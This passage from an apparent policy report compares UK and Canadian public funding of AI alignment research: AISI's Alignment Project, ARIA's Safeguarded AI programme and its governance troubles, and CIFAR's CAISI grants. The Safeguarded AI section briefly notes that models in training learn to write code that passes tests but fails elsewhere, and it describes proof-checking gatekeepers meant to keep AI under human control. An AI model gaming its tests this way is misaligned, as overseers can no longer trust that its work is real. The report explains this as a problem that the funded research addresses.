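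The £315,000 subsidy limit on organisations that sell goods or services was a more definite constraint. It is less than a third of the fund's largest grant. AISI gave the example of a research body that sells AI models commercially, which might count as an enterprise, while a university doing basic research would not. A non-profit that earns part of its income by testing models for companies might or might not count as one, and many of the most experienced alignment groups are non-profits. Companies in the coalition's investment route did not face this problem, because private backers supplied that money.

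Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covered all eligible costs but fixed and paid them in pounds, so overseas winners would gain or lose as the exchange rate moved. Staff costs needed a full audit trail. The fund did not pay for training, because teams should already have the skills they needed, or for equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ended. Lead applicants had to have an employment contract with the host institution, which ruled out most PhD students.

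DSIT wrote its standard agreement only for the projects it paid for, and warned that the other funders might use different terms. Two teams in the same round could therefore have quite different contracts, one of them closed to negotiation. Refusing to negotiate was the ministry's own choice, and an intermediary might have been more flexible. The subsidy limit, however, applies to public money whoever hands it out, so a government could not avoid it by delegating its grants to a charity or an agency.

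### The team leaves and the fund lapses

In February 2026 AISI wrote that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It had already told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in later rounds, which gave the many teams that had narrowly missed the shortlist a reason to keep working on their ideas.

Meanwhile, the people who had run the first round were setting up a non-profit research organisation. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team and colleagues from Timaeus, a small group that studies AI training using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. They launched it as Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. More researchers from AISI's alignment team joined them.

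The founders argued that the experiments under way in AI companies were unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligent system existed, that building one would go well. They wanted one organisation to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, with AI systems doing much of the research. They wanted it to be large because companies may share their newest models only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security, and a large organisation can spread that expense over many projects. It is also easier to raise money for one large organisation than for many small ones. They hoped to start with $100–150 million, about three to four times what the Alignment Project had awarded in total, and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

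They also explained why they had not joined an AI company. They thought that outsiders can speak out more loudly if they discover that alignment is very hard, and that the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches. They did not make a similar comparison with staying in government, so one can only guess why they left AISI.

Resolution's research interests include learning theory and mechanism design (the economics of setting rules and incentives), which were also among the fields of the fund's 60 projects. This overlap suggests that the fund's priorities came largely from a handful of researchers, and those researchers took much of the reasoning behind the priorities with them when they left. The overlap is no sign of impropriety, since people who can judge a field have usually worked in it. The researchers may also return to grantmaking, this time privately, because Resolution's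 founders wrote that it might explore regranting in future. The most experienced manager for a later government's public alignment fund could then be a charity made up partly of former government staff.

By June 2026 AISI was recruiting a new scientific leader to run the institute jointly with its director. AISI's advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*, asked for a substantial record of original research on advanced AI. It listed alignment among AISI's research areas and the Alignment Project among the institute's achievements.

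On 22 July 2026, the Prime Minister abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Science and innovation, which had shared a ministry with AISI since 2023, went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

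AISI's website was slow to reflect the move. Its home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, and its pages carried the same description and DSIT's logo at the end of November. The government's fact sheet is more reliable, so AISI almost certainly answers to the Cabinet Office now, though the formal transfer may have come later than the announcement.

By August the AI Security Institute (AISI) had removed the promise of a summer round from the fund's website and posted a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to run other academic grants. In October HM Treasury said its extra £120 million for the institute was for research, technical standards and testing AI systems, and did not mention grants. The fund's site listed no new alignment call in August and the Treasury did not announce one, but AISI may still open one under another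 name.

The notice on the fund's website gives no reason for the change of plan, and the dates alone can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Losing the people who had acted as research sponsors would make a second round harder to run. Breaking up a ministry tends to keep its officials busy for months. AISI may also have preferred a different kind of grant, as its reference to academic programmes hints.

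DSIT's grantees signed their agreements with that ministry, so another department, presumably the Cabinet Office, must now pay them and judge their results. Any team whose research sponsor has left also needs a new expert contact at AISI. Researchers who prepared for the summer round had nothing to apply for, because the promise of a second round lasted only about six months. The expertise and the commitment discussed in the previous section both failed in the same year, although AISI's general budget went up.

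### Should AISI fund research at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should not run its own fund. They think that technical staff are its most critical asset and that it must avoid overstretching them, so it should concentrate on work where it can add something unique. They give research funding as an example of work it should avoid.

Their worry comes from a crisis over AISI's main job, testing new models before their release. AISI has no legal power to demand the models and depends on the goodwill of AI companies. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build other strengths, such as helping British firms that check AI systems and leading research on topics like verifying AI agents. For research,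 they recommend a partnership with ARIA, the arm's-length agency, in which AISI would help set priorities and lend technical staff.

Their concern about staff time is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor needs 15 minutes for each outline, three days for each shortlisted proposal and half a day a month for each funded project. Screening 800 outlines then takes about five working weeks, assessing the 101 shortlisted proposals takes about 300 working days, and monitoring 60 projects takes 30 days a month. The total is roughly three full-time researchers in the first year. An institute with more than 100 technical staff could easily spare three people, but biologists and cyber specialists cannot do most of this work. It falls on the alignment team, and three people might be a large part of that team.

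There are also arguments for AISI keeping its fund. It had already run three funding schemes, so the question is whether it should stop. The grants gave its staff a close look at the plans of 101 research teams outside the big companies, which testing did not. A grant for theoretical work also doesn't depend on whether a company, or the White House, lets AISI see a new model. This makes a fund one of the few ways an institute like this can still affect the science when access is uncertain.

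AISI's own advice strengthens the case for public money. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned at the end of November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that accepts this has a reason to pay for better methods, but the warning does not settle who should choose the projects. AISI finds the weaknesses in today's methods, so it is well placed to say what research would address them, but it could give that advice to ARIA or a research council just as well.

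The strength of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's argument therefore depends on AISI's staff. In the summer of 2025, when AISI had its alignment researchers, it could run a fund at little extra cost and probably choose projects better than most agencies. Without them, it would have to hire new experts before it could open a call, and it would also need those experts for its own research. Until it has rebuilt the team, the partnership with ARIA looks like the better use of its few remaining alignment specialists, since they could help choose the topics while ARIA handled the contracts and payments.

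## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: an arm's-length agency with a programme director

The partnership that Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend would link AISI to an agency that chooses research very differently. ARIA hires an expert for a few years, gives that person tens of millions of pounds to spend, and expects them to change or stop projects as they learn. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project has awarded. In just over two years, ARIA has cancelled the programme's £18 million call for machine-learning research and replaced the programme director, and ARIA's chair has resigned over a job at an AI company.

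### What the ARIA Act allows

Parliament set up ARIA through the ARIA Act 2022 to fund research that could bring large benefits but may well fail. The Act lets ARIA give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure", and ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) bases the agency's approach to risk on this clause. When a project fails, ARIA's chief executive, who is its accounting officer, can point to the clause, whereas ministry officials have no similar provision to cite.

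Ministers control ARIA's total budget and some of its top appointments, but ARIA chooses the projects. The sponsor ministry pays ARIA by grant-in-aid, within a spending limit that Parliament approves each year. The minister appoints the chair and the other non-executive directors. The chair proposes the chief executive and the executive directors, and the minister can refuse consent only on national security grounds. When the government abolished DSIT in July 2026, ARIA passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Unlike AISI's grantees, ARIA's kept the same funder because they had signed their agreements with ARIA itself.

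The Act also exempts ARIA from the procurement rules that bind most public bodies, so the agency can decide how formal each purchase should be. Most of the research awards listed in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June 2026 followed a competition. ARIA used a looser "market assessment" for two contracts of more than £4 million each in a computing programme, and gave a law firm a £432,000 contract without competition.

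Parliament also left ARIA outside freedom-of-information law. ARIA publishes its larger contracts and payments every three months, along with its Board members' interests, but nobody can demand its internal emails or the scores that evaluators gave a proposal. A journalist can still request the sponsor ministry's papers, but these may not cover much of what happens inside a programme, so most of what outsiders know about ARIA's decisions comes from ARIA.

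Subsidy law applies to ARIA as it does to AISI. For organisations that sell goods or services, ARIA pays for basic research with a special grant and buys more mature research under contract, with profit capped at 10%. Hash, a small software company, has a £6.5 million research contract with ARIA. A ministry could in principle use similar contracts, but it would have to follow procurement rules.

### One director instead of a panel

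An ARIA programme director first publishes a programme thesis, which argues that a neglected field could achieve something important, and invites criticism of it. The director then designs calls for each part of the plan, sets technical goals for the winning teams, and follows their progress through quarterly reports. Outside evaluators help assess the proposals. A peer-review panel, by contrast, typically scores proposals against published criteria and then disbands. It does not write the call, and it cannot redirect the money a year later to where it would do more good.

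This arrangement suits research whose parts depend on each other. In Safeguarded AI, some teams develop a mathematical language and others build the software that uses it. A panel that scored each proposal separately might fund the software but not the language it needs. A director can fund both and ask one team to adapt its work to the other's.

Directors can also enlarge a project quickly. In June 2026 ARIA amended its research contract with Galois, an American software verification company, raising the total from about £177,000 to £3.4 million. ARIA does not state which programme the contract belongs to. The first contract may have served as a cheap test, a sensible approach when nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. But the competition for a small contract can then decide who gets a large one.

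A director's mistaken hunch can shape a whole programme, because no colleague's opposite hunch balances it. In the model of delegation described earlier, a director may have a larger lean than a panel. The published thesis at least lets the ministry and applicants see which way the director leans.

A programme can also stall when its director is away, because a director is much harder to replace than a panel member. ARIA has paused Collective Flourishing, a programme on helping groups make complex decisions, while its director is on extended leave.

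ARIA took its model from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and its supporters can cite DARPA's successes. One is HACMS, a programme that showed engineers could use mathematical proof to make working software much more secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her experience is relevant to Safeguarded AI, which uses the same methods, but one successful programme doesn't show how often DARPA's directors were wrong, or what review panels would have achieved with the same money.

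### Staff and running costs

Directors need staff to handle contracts, money and law. At the end of March 2026 ARIA had 86 staff, equivalent to 81.5 full-time posts, up from about 50 posts a year earlier. It also hires outside firms for some routine work, including a communications company on a 13-month contract worth £911,250.

ARIA spent £152.3 million in 2025–26, of which £128.5 million went to research, £10.4 million to staff and £13.3 million to other operating costs. Staff and operating costs together made up about 16% of spending, down from 46% the year before, when most research teams had not yet started invoicing. They were equal to about 11% of the £221 million in new agreements that ARIA signed during the year, which may be a fairer base for a young agency. Both percentages include the cost of the directors' scientific work. A research council that relies on peer review gets much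 of the equivalent work from academics, whose time mostly does not appear in its accounts.

ARIA also differs from a ministry unit such as AISI in pay. About a quarter of its employees earned £140,000 or more in 2025–26, and the chief executive's salary was over £380,000. Ministers set the chief executive's pay, but ARIA's Board sets the programme directors' pay on the advice of a committee.

ARIA also spent £31.7 million less than its limit for the year, and it does not try to spend up to the limit. Its model depends on stopping weak projects, and directors who can return unspent money have no reason to keep one going just to use up a budget by 31 March.

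### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, also known as davidad. ARIA published the programme's thesis in early 2024, and work began in mid-2024.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Under the original plan, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI system would propose a way of running the grid and prove that the proposal met the specification in the model. A separate "gatekeeper" would check the proof and block any proposal that failed. People would not have to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

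The guarantee would be only as reliable as the model and the specification. If the engineers forgot that storms can bring down power lines, there could still be a blackout despite a correct proof. The programme therefore also paid for research on interfaces that help people write and check specifications, and on how to decide whose idea of acceptable risk goes into them.

Dalrymple's plan also had a political aim. If gatekeepers worked in valuable industries, governments and companies might agree that powerful AI should be deployed only through them. The programme was therefore a bet on one route to keeping AI under human control, and much narrower than the Alignment Project's 60 grants.

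ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes calls for three technical areas, which the agency has since rearranged.

| Work | First plan | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing and checking proofs | Technical Area 1: theory, software, interfaces and social research | Still Technical Area 1, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | Technical Area 2: £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
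| Applications | Technical Area 3: energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications and other fields | Now Technical Area 2, starting with cybersecurity |

Work on the tools attracted an unusual mixture of mathematicians and software engineers, because the theory had to describe very different systems in one language. For example, a computer-controlled power station combines continuous physical change with step-by-step logic, and wind or demand adds randomness. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. In June it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a one-year grant of about £202,000 under Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area in which the programme began.

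### The call that ARIA cancelled

ARIA planned the £18 million machine-learning grant in two phases. In Phase 1 it paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In Phase 2 it would choose one non-profit, with strong governance and security, to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper approach needed.

Dalrymple changed his mind in 2025, shortly before the Phase 2 deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, matched his impression. He concluded that companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, which made a separate team much less valuable.

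Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Antony Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could, and he agreed. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved the idea on a call, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the work on tools.

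A panel would probably have handled this badly. Its members would have ranked the proposals and perhaps funded the best one, because their job was to compare them, not to ask whether the call still made sense. If they had rejected every proposal, the decision would have come weeks or months later. At a research council, moving £18 million to a different purpose would usually need a new call with its own approvals.

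Later progress has supported Dalrymple's forecast of AI capabilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools on its own, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A team that started in early 2026 with £18 million would have struggled to keep ahead of models improving this quickly.

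The forecast does not settle whether cancelling was right, because the grant would also have supported a non-profit with the staff and security to do advanced machine learning outside the companies. Companies may supply the technical abilities by default, but they will not supply an independent organisation. Resolution's founders made a similar argument in 2026. Dalrymple may have judged that £18 million was too little to build such an organisation, but he didn't discuss the question in the interview.

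### What it cost the applicants

The teams bore some of the cost of the cancellation. Dalrymple did not discuss this in the interview either, but the structure of the call gives an idea of the amount. For illustration, if five teams of four people each spent three and a half months on their proposals, at £100,000 per person per year, the total would be about £580,000, or 3% of the grant. ARIA's Phase 1 funding was meant to cover this work, so public money probably paid for most of it.

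The teams' uncompensated losses are harder to estimate. A team that hoped to set up a new non-profit may have recruited people, turned down other grants or asked a university for leave. But if Dalrymple was going to reject everyone, cancelling early saved the teams the last days of writing and a wait of weeks or months. Cancelling was worse for applicants only if one of them would have changed his mind, which he thought less likely than not.

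A sudden cancellation also affects later calls, because a strong team with other options may decide not to spend months on an ARIA proposal if the call could disappear. Braun and Guston's point that funders can fail researchers applies here, although ARIA had not yet promised the £18 million to anyone. Paying for proposals, as ARIA did in Phase 1, is a good answer to this problem. For its current cybersecurity call, ARIA instead lets teams apply at any time and warns them in the terms that it may make no awards in a given round or may close the call early.

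If ARIA has agreed to support a PhD student for the whole degree and then ends the project early, it keeps paying the student. It does not give feedback to unsuccessful applicants, and neither does AISI at its first stage.

### From controlling AI to checking software

The programme's purpose changed along with its budget. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a firewall (software that controls which connections a network accepts) mathematically proven to be secure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where AI can help more people attack them.

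Ammann also gave a political reason for the change. She thought governments and companies had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI, so the programme should concentrate on making society more resilient. AI systems can now write more software in an hour than a team once could in months, and people cannot check it all. The programme funds tools that would let many AI agents write software along with proofs that it behaves correctly.

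Some of this is still alignment research. Models in training commonly learn to score well without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Requiring a proof makes this harder, because a proof has to cover every case. One part of the programme also studies how people can oversee research by AI systems that work much faster than they do. But a verified firewall that protects a power station from attackers does little to align an AI system with what its users want.

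A government might call this drift if it had given ARIA the £59 million specifically for alignment, but no ministry did so, and the Act leaves the choice of subject to the agency. If a ministry did fund alignment through an agency like ARIA, the freedom that let Dalrymple drop an outdated plan in a few conversations would also let a director move the money out of alignment altogether. The ministry could prevent this by fixing the purpose of the money in its agreement and leaving the methods open, much like the ceiling in Holmström's model.

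The new direction is also close to the expertise of Kathleen Fisher, whom ARIA had already chosen as its next chief executive when Dalrymple described it. His example of what verified software could do was HACMS, a programme she had started at DARPA. There is no sign that she influenced the decision, and cybersecurity is a reasonable choice on its merits. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether an agency had followed the evidence or its leaders' interests.

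### A new director

On 30 April 2026 ARIA announced that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA believes fixed terms force directors to cut failing projects and support promising ones quickly. They also bring in new people and ideas, and let scientists return to their fields afterwards. Fisher said a fixed term was "an invitation to be bold" and that she had experienced this at DARPA.

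The argument is plausible, but it comes from ARIA staff, in an article that also invites readers to apply for the job. A short term could equally push a director towards projects that show results within three years, which would suit theoretical alignment research poorly. Safeguarded AI offers little evidence that the deadline caused the bold decision. Dalrymple said he cancelled the call because of the pace of AI progress, and did not mention his own term.

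The handover compares well with AISI, where the people who ran the fund left and no second round followed. ARIA had planned for directors to leave, while AISI apparently had not planned for its whole team to go. Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI from the start, so the researchers gained a director who already knew their work. They also kept their funding, because the programme already had signed agreements, a budget and an end date in late 2027.

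Losing people is still a risk at ARIA. Its chief finance and operating officer left in March 2026, a month after Gur left as chief executive, and staff turnover for the year was 17%. ARIA added "key personnel changes and business continuity" to its main operational risks. It now documents how its important teams and processes work so that successors can take over. Such records can preserve procedures better than a director's judgement about which team is likely to succeed.

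### The chair's job at Anthropic

Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had also advised the government on AI policy. In September 2026 he became managing director of international affairs at the AI company Anthropic. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at* describes the new job as full-time. He planned to keep both posts, and ARIA's sponsor ministry had agreed.

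The science minister, Chris McDonald, later explained in a letter to the House of Commons science committee that officials had learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards with the ministry's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might be thought to benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA could not be used to help the company.

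The news became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that it created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI, and she asked what assessment had been made and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign. He announced it the next day, saying that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

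ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers. It held commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers, according to a report by the news site Sifted, cited in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Anthropic said that ARIA's executives had handled the agency's dealings with the company and that Clifford could not see them. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper.

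ARIA's ordinary rules already kept him away from grants. Board members and advisers cannot take part in funding decisions or see proposals. Staff and their families cannot apply for money, and ARIA does not use evaluators with a conflict of interest. These rules deal well with the most obvious form of capture, steering a grant to a friend or employer.

The chair proposes the chief executive, sets the chief executive's objectives, and leads the Board that agrees the agency's strategy and appetite for risk. Recusal works for a single decision, such as whether to sign a contract with Anthropic, but is much harder to apply to a strategy in which most programmes involve AI. Dalrymple, for instance, said that Safeguarded AI's free tools could help AI companies train their next models. A Board discussion about expanding the programme would therefore concern both Anthropic and its competitors, and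 it would not be clear whether Clifford should leave the room.

McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November while the ministry began arranging the search for a successor, and set stricter terms for those weeks. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Going by the letter's summary of the terms, one was looser than in August, because Clifford now had to withdraw from decisions about the AI sector only if they might benefit Anthropic disproportionately.

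The letter did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal to be enough. McDonald did ask his officials to look at how the ministry could strengthen its management of conflicts. The question will come up again, because people who understand advanced AI well enough to guide a funder often work for AI companies. Max Jaderberg, a member of ARIA's Board until 2030, is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, advises ARIA, and DeepMind is an unpaid partner in its programmes. A board member and an adviser each have less power than the chair, and drug discovery is some distance from AI safety.

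The committee acted only after Clifford's job became public, though it then did so within days. Its members had first questioned ARIA's leaders in September 2025, more than three years after Parliament passed the Act (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). An agency that ministers cannot direct and that freedom-of-information law does not cover depends heavily on such outside attention. A ministry setting up such an agency could reduce this dependence by stating, before it appoints a chair, which employers the chair may not join while in office.

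## Canada: grants run by an independent research charity

Canada delegated further than the UK did with ARIA, which is a public body whose chair a minister appoints. When Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024, it assigned more than half of the budget to CIFAR, a research charity founded in 1982 that also receives money from provinces, foundations and companies. CIFAR names the programme's scientific leaders, writes the calls for proposals and selects the grant recipients.

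### How Canada divided the work

The sponsor ministry is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). According to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for its minister, CAISI has an office inside the ministry that coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carries out government-directed projects. By late 2025 it had started 13, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CIFAR runs the programme for independent researchers, who propose their own projects.

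CAISI began with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR's share is C$27 million, under a contribution agreement that runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to ISED's public register, *Grants and Contributions*. In Canada, a contribution is a conditional payment that the recipient must account for. The register lists the purpose of the whole programme as providing contributions to CIFAR, so ISED designed it around one recipient.

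ISED fixed the sum, the end date and the results it expects, which include knowledge that policy-makers can use and the retention of skilled researchers in Canada. It also has some influence over the topics. A federal advisory group advises on CAISI's research priorities, and in at least one call CIFAR required applicants to explain how their project fitted them. If no independent researcher takes up a subject, the government can give it to the National Research Council. But CIFAR chooses the projects, and it is unclear from the register whether ISED could refuse a particular award.

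These limits work like the ceiling in Holmström's model, but they leave CIFAR a lot of discretion. Alignment is one of several priorities, alongside synthetic content and risk governance, so CIFAR could spend very little on alignment without breaking its agreement.

### CIFAR's calls

CIFAR had made four sets of awards by the end of March 2026.

| Call | Open to applicants | Awards announced | Projects | Size of each award |
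|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | from early February 2025 or before | 4 June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks | from early February 2025 or before | 19 November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 |
| Alignment Project (run by AISI) | 30 July to 10 September 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, possibly a second |
| Catalyst Projects for the social sciences and humanities | 3 October to 14 November 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 8 | up to C$70,000 a year for two years |

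The opening dates of the earliest two calls are approximate. They are inferred from the order of CIFAR's news items in the grants directory Granted AI, where both calls come before an announcement of 3 February 2025. If that order is right, at least four months passed between the Catalyst call and the awards, and more than nine months between the Solution Networks call and the awards.

The CAISI Research Council advises CIFAR on the programme. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) listed 11 members. Five were Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, researchers whom CIFAR appoints and funds to work in Canada. They included the programme's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. Three other members worked for the national AI institutes where the chairs are based: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Another ran CIFAR's AI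 strategy. The remaining two were Joel Martin of the National Research Council and Mathias Lécuyer of the University of British Columbia.

The co-directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that the programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave the possible long-term threat to humanity's survival for later. The ten Catalyst Grants, described by Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, fit that plan. Gillian Hadfield is using debates between AI agents to improve how they reason about norms, and Yoshua Bengio is building a monitor for AI agents, both of which are alignment research. Other grants fund a tool for spotting foreign interference and safety systems for self-driving chemistry laboratories.

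The two Solution Networks are larger and longer collaborations than the Catalyst Grants, and neither is about alignment. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* describes one that protects courts from AI-generated evidence and one that reduces bias against dialects. Together with the Catalyst Grants, they add up to C$2.4 million, the total Davidson (2026) reports for 2025 in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*.

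CIFAR's call for social scientists, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), shows the procedure most clearly. The Research Council and outside experts scored the proposals, with 35% of the marks for likely benefit to society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' record and for feasibility, and 10% for the mix of disciplines. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and to decide in January 2026, seven to eleven weeks after the call closed. It funded eight, for a total of over C$1 million, and announced them 19 weeks after the close (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). As with AISI, applicants may have heard the results well before the public did.

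By then CIFAR had committed about C$4.5 million, a sixth of its C$27 million, and nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed. The money also has to cover staff, meetings and support for postdoctoral researchers, and new programmes usually spend slowly at first. Even so, CIFAR will have to award money several times faster than it did in 2025 to spend the rest by March 2029.

### The four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project

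In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI and CIFAR would join AISI's Alignment Project. Canada contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, and this is the only part of CIFAR's programme that is entirely about alignment. A ministry can set money aside in this way for a subject it thinks its intermediary may neglect, whether or not that was ISED's motive.

Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the four projects.

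- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together.
- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is testing whether corrective training after a model's release can be trusted to remove bad behaviour, or whether developers need something more fundamental.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is adapting the statistics of rare events to estimate failure rates too small for ordinary testing to reveal.
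- Yonatan Kahn of Toronto is generating artificial data from particle physics, where the right answers are known, to study how models learn.

Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with computing power and expert support, and may get a second year. Four one-year grants cost C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 would pay for a second year for two of them. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to find more money or extend only some of the grants.

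CIFAR has explained little about how it chose them. Its announcement does not name a panel, list criteria or give the number of Canadian proposals it considered. Canadians applied through AISI's website and went through the same first stage as everyone else, so CIFAR probably picked from Canadian proposals that AISI had already shortlisted. If so, AISI's experts did most of the technical screening, and CIFAR benefited from an alignment team it did not have to hire. Much of that team has left, so CIFAR would have to do without its help in a future round.

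### What an existing network is worth

Canada's programme started quickly. CIFAR announced ten projects less than seven months after its agreement took effect, while AISI opened its first, smaller call about eleven months after the British government set it up. This comparison somewhat overstates CIFAR's relative speed, because AISI was also building a testing organisation in those months. Still, CIFAR had an advantage because it had led Canada's AI research strategy since 2017 and knew most of the people it wanted to reach. For the social-science call, it even offered to introduce applicants to computer scientists.

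ISED also avoided AISI's hiring problem, because it needed only staff who could manage an agreement. But interviewees for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said that high turnover among its operational staff made it harder to manage agreements with bodies like CIFAR. This turnover is a good reason to put the grants elsewhere, but it also means that the people overseeing the charity may be new to the job. The National Research Council helps with oversight, because its scientists work on AI safety and one of its senior officers sits on CIFAR's Research Council.

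The programme continued to make awards after a change of minister. François-Philippe Champagne was in charge at the launch, and Evan Solomon had taken over by mid-2025. Recipients of CIFAR's earlier Catalyst grants, which were not about safety, praised their quick approval and minimal paperwork. Under its older AI agreement, CIFAR also carried money over from one year to the next, which should make it easier to fund a project across the end of a financial year.

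The available figure for running costs is low, but it is a poor guide to this programme. ISED's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* (2022) found that CIFAR kept 7% of the money for the national AI strategy to pay for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society. The other 93% went to three institutes in large transfers. Running competitions for C$100,000 grants must cost more per dollar awarded.

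### Chairs as applicants and judges

The main risk comes from the same network. CIFAR administers C$162.2 million for its AI chairs, who numbered 143 in May 2026 according to The Logic (2026). In the safety programme, all ten Catalyst Grants and three of the four Alignment Project awards went to teams that included a chair. Kahn's award was the exception.

Chairs may have won on merit, because CIFAR chose them as some of the best AI researchers in the country. CIFAR's earlier Catalyst grants also required applicants to work with a chair, and the safety call may have kept that rule. Or judges who are chairs, or who work beside chairs, may favour the kind of research that chairs do. CIFAR's announcements don't include the number of applicants or how many were chairs, so an outsider can't tell these explanations apart. Only two of the eight winning teams in the social-science call included a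 named chair, but the lead applicant had to be a social scientist or humanities scholar, which most chairs are not.

Sheila McIlraith, a chair at the Vector Institute, was a member of the Research Council and also won a Catalyst Grant. She may well have withdrawn from the discussion, and there is no sign that she did anything wrong, but the announcement does not mention a recusal. The later social-science call has no rule on conflicts of interest, whereas ARIA publicly bars its board members and advisers from funding decisions. CIFAR's visible safeguards are the outside experts, the published weights (which limit how much an applicant's reputation can count) and the three Council seats that it advertised to anyone active in Canadian AI. Grantees also report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and they present their findings to the Council that helped choose them.

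Even if every decision is fair, ISED may be paying for some research that would have happened anyway. Chairs already have flexible five-year funding, and interviewees for the 2025 evaluation praised that funding for letting them turn quickly to new subjects, including AI safety. An extra C$100,000 would probably make more difference to a researcher without a chair. CIFAR also has its own reason to support chairs, because ISED judges its other agreement with CIFAR partly by how many chairs it attracts and keeps.

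The applicant pool is also national. In the social-science call, each principal investigator needed a faculty post at a Canadian university, so independent researchers and most non-profits could not lead projects, though teams could include partners from abroad. The Alignment Project took applications from abroad. Canada has few alignment specialists, so a rule like this leaves CIFAR choosing among people who mostly know each other and the judges.

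### What parliament and the evaluators see

The public register has a single entry for CIFAR's C$27 million and does not list the grants that CIFAR makes with it. A member of parliament has to go to CIFAR's website to find out who received the money. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), the briefing papers for Solomon's hearing that December, covered the Catalyst Grants and Solution Networks in a few lines, without the recipients or the sums. Parliament would normally learn more about grants that a ministry signs itself.

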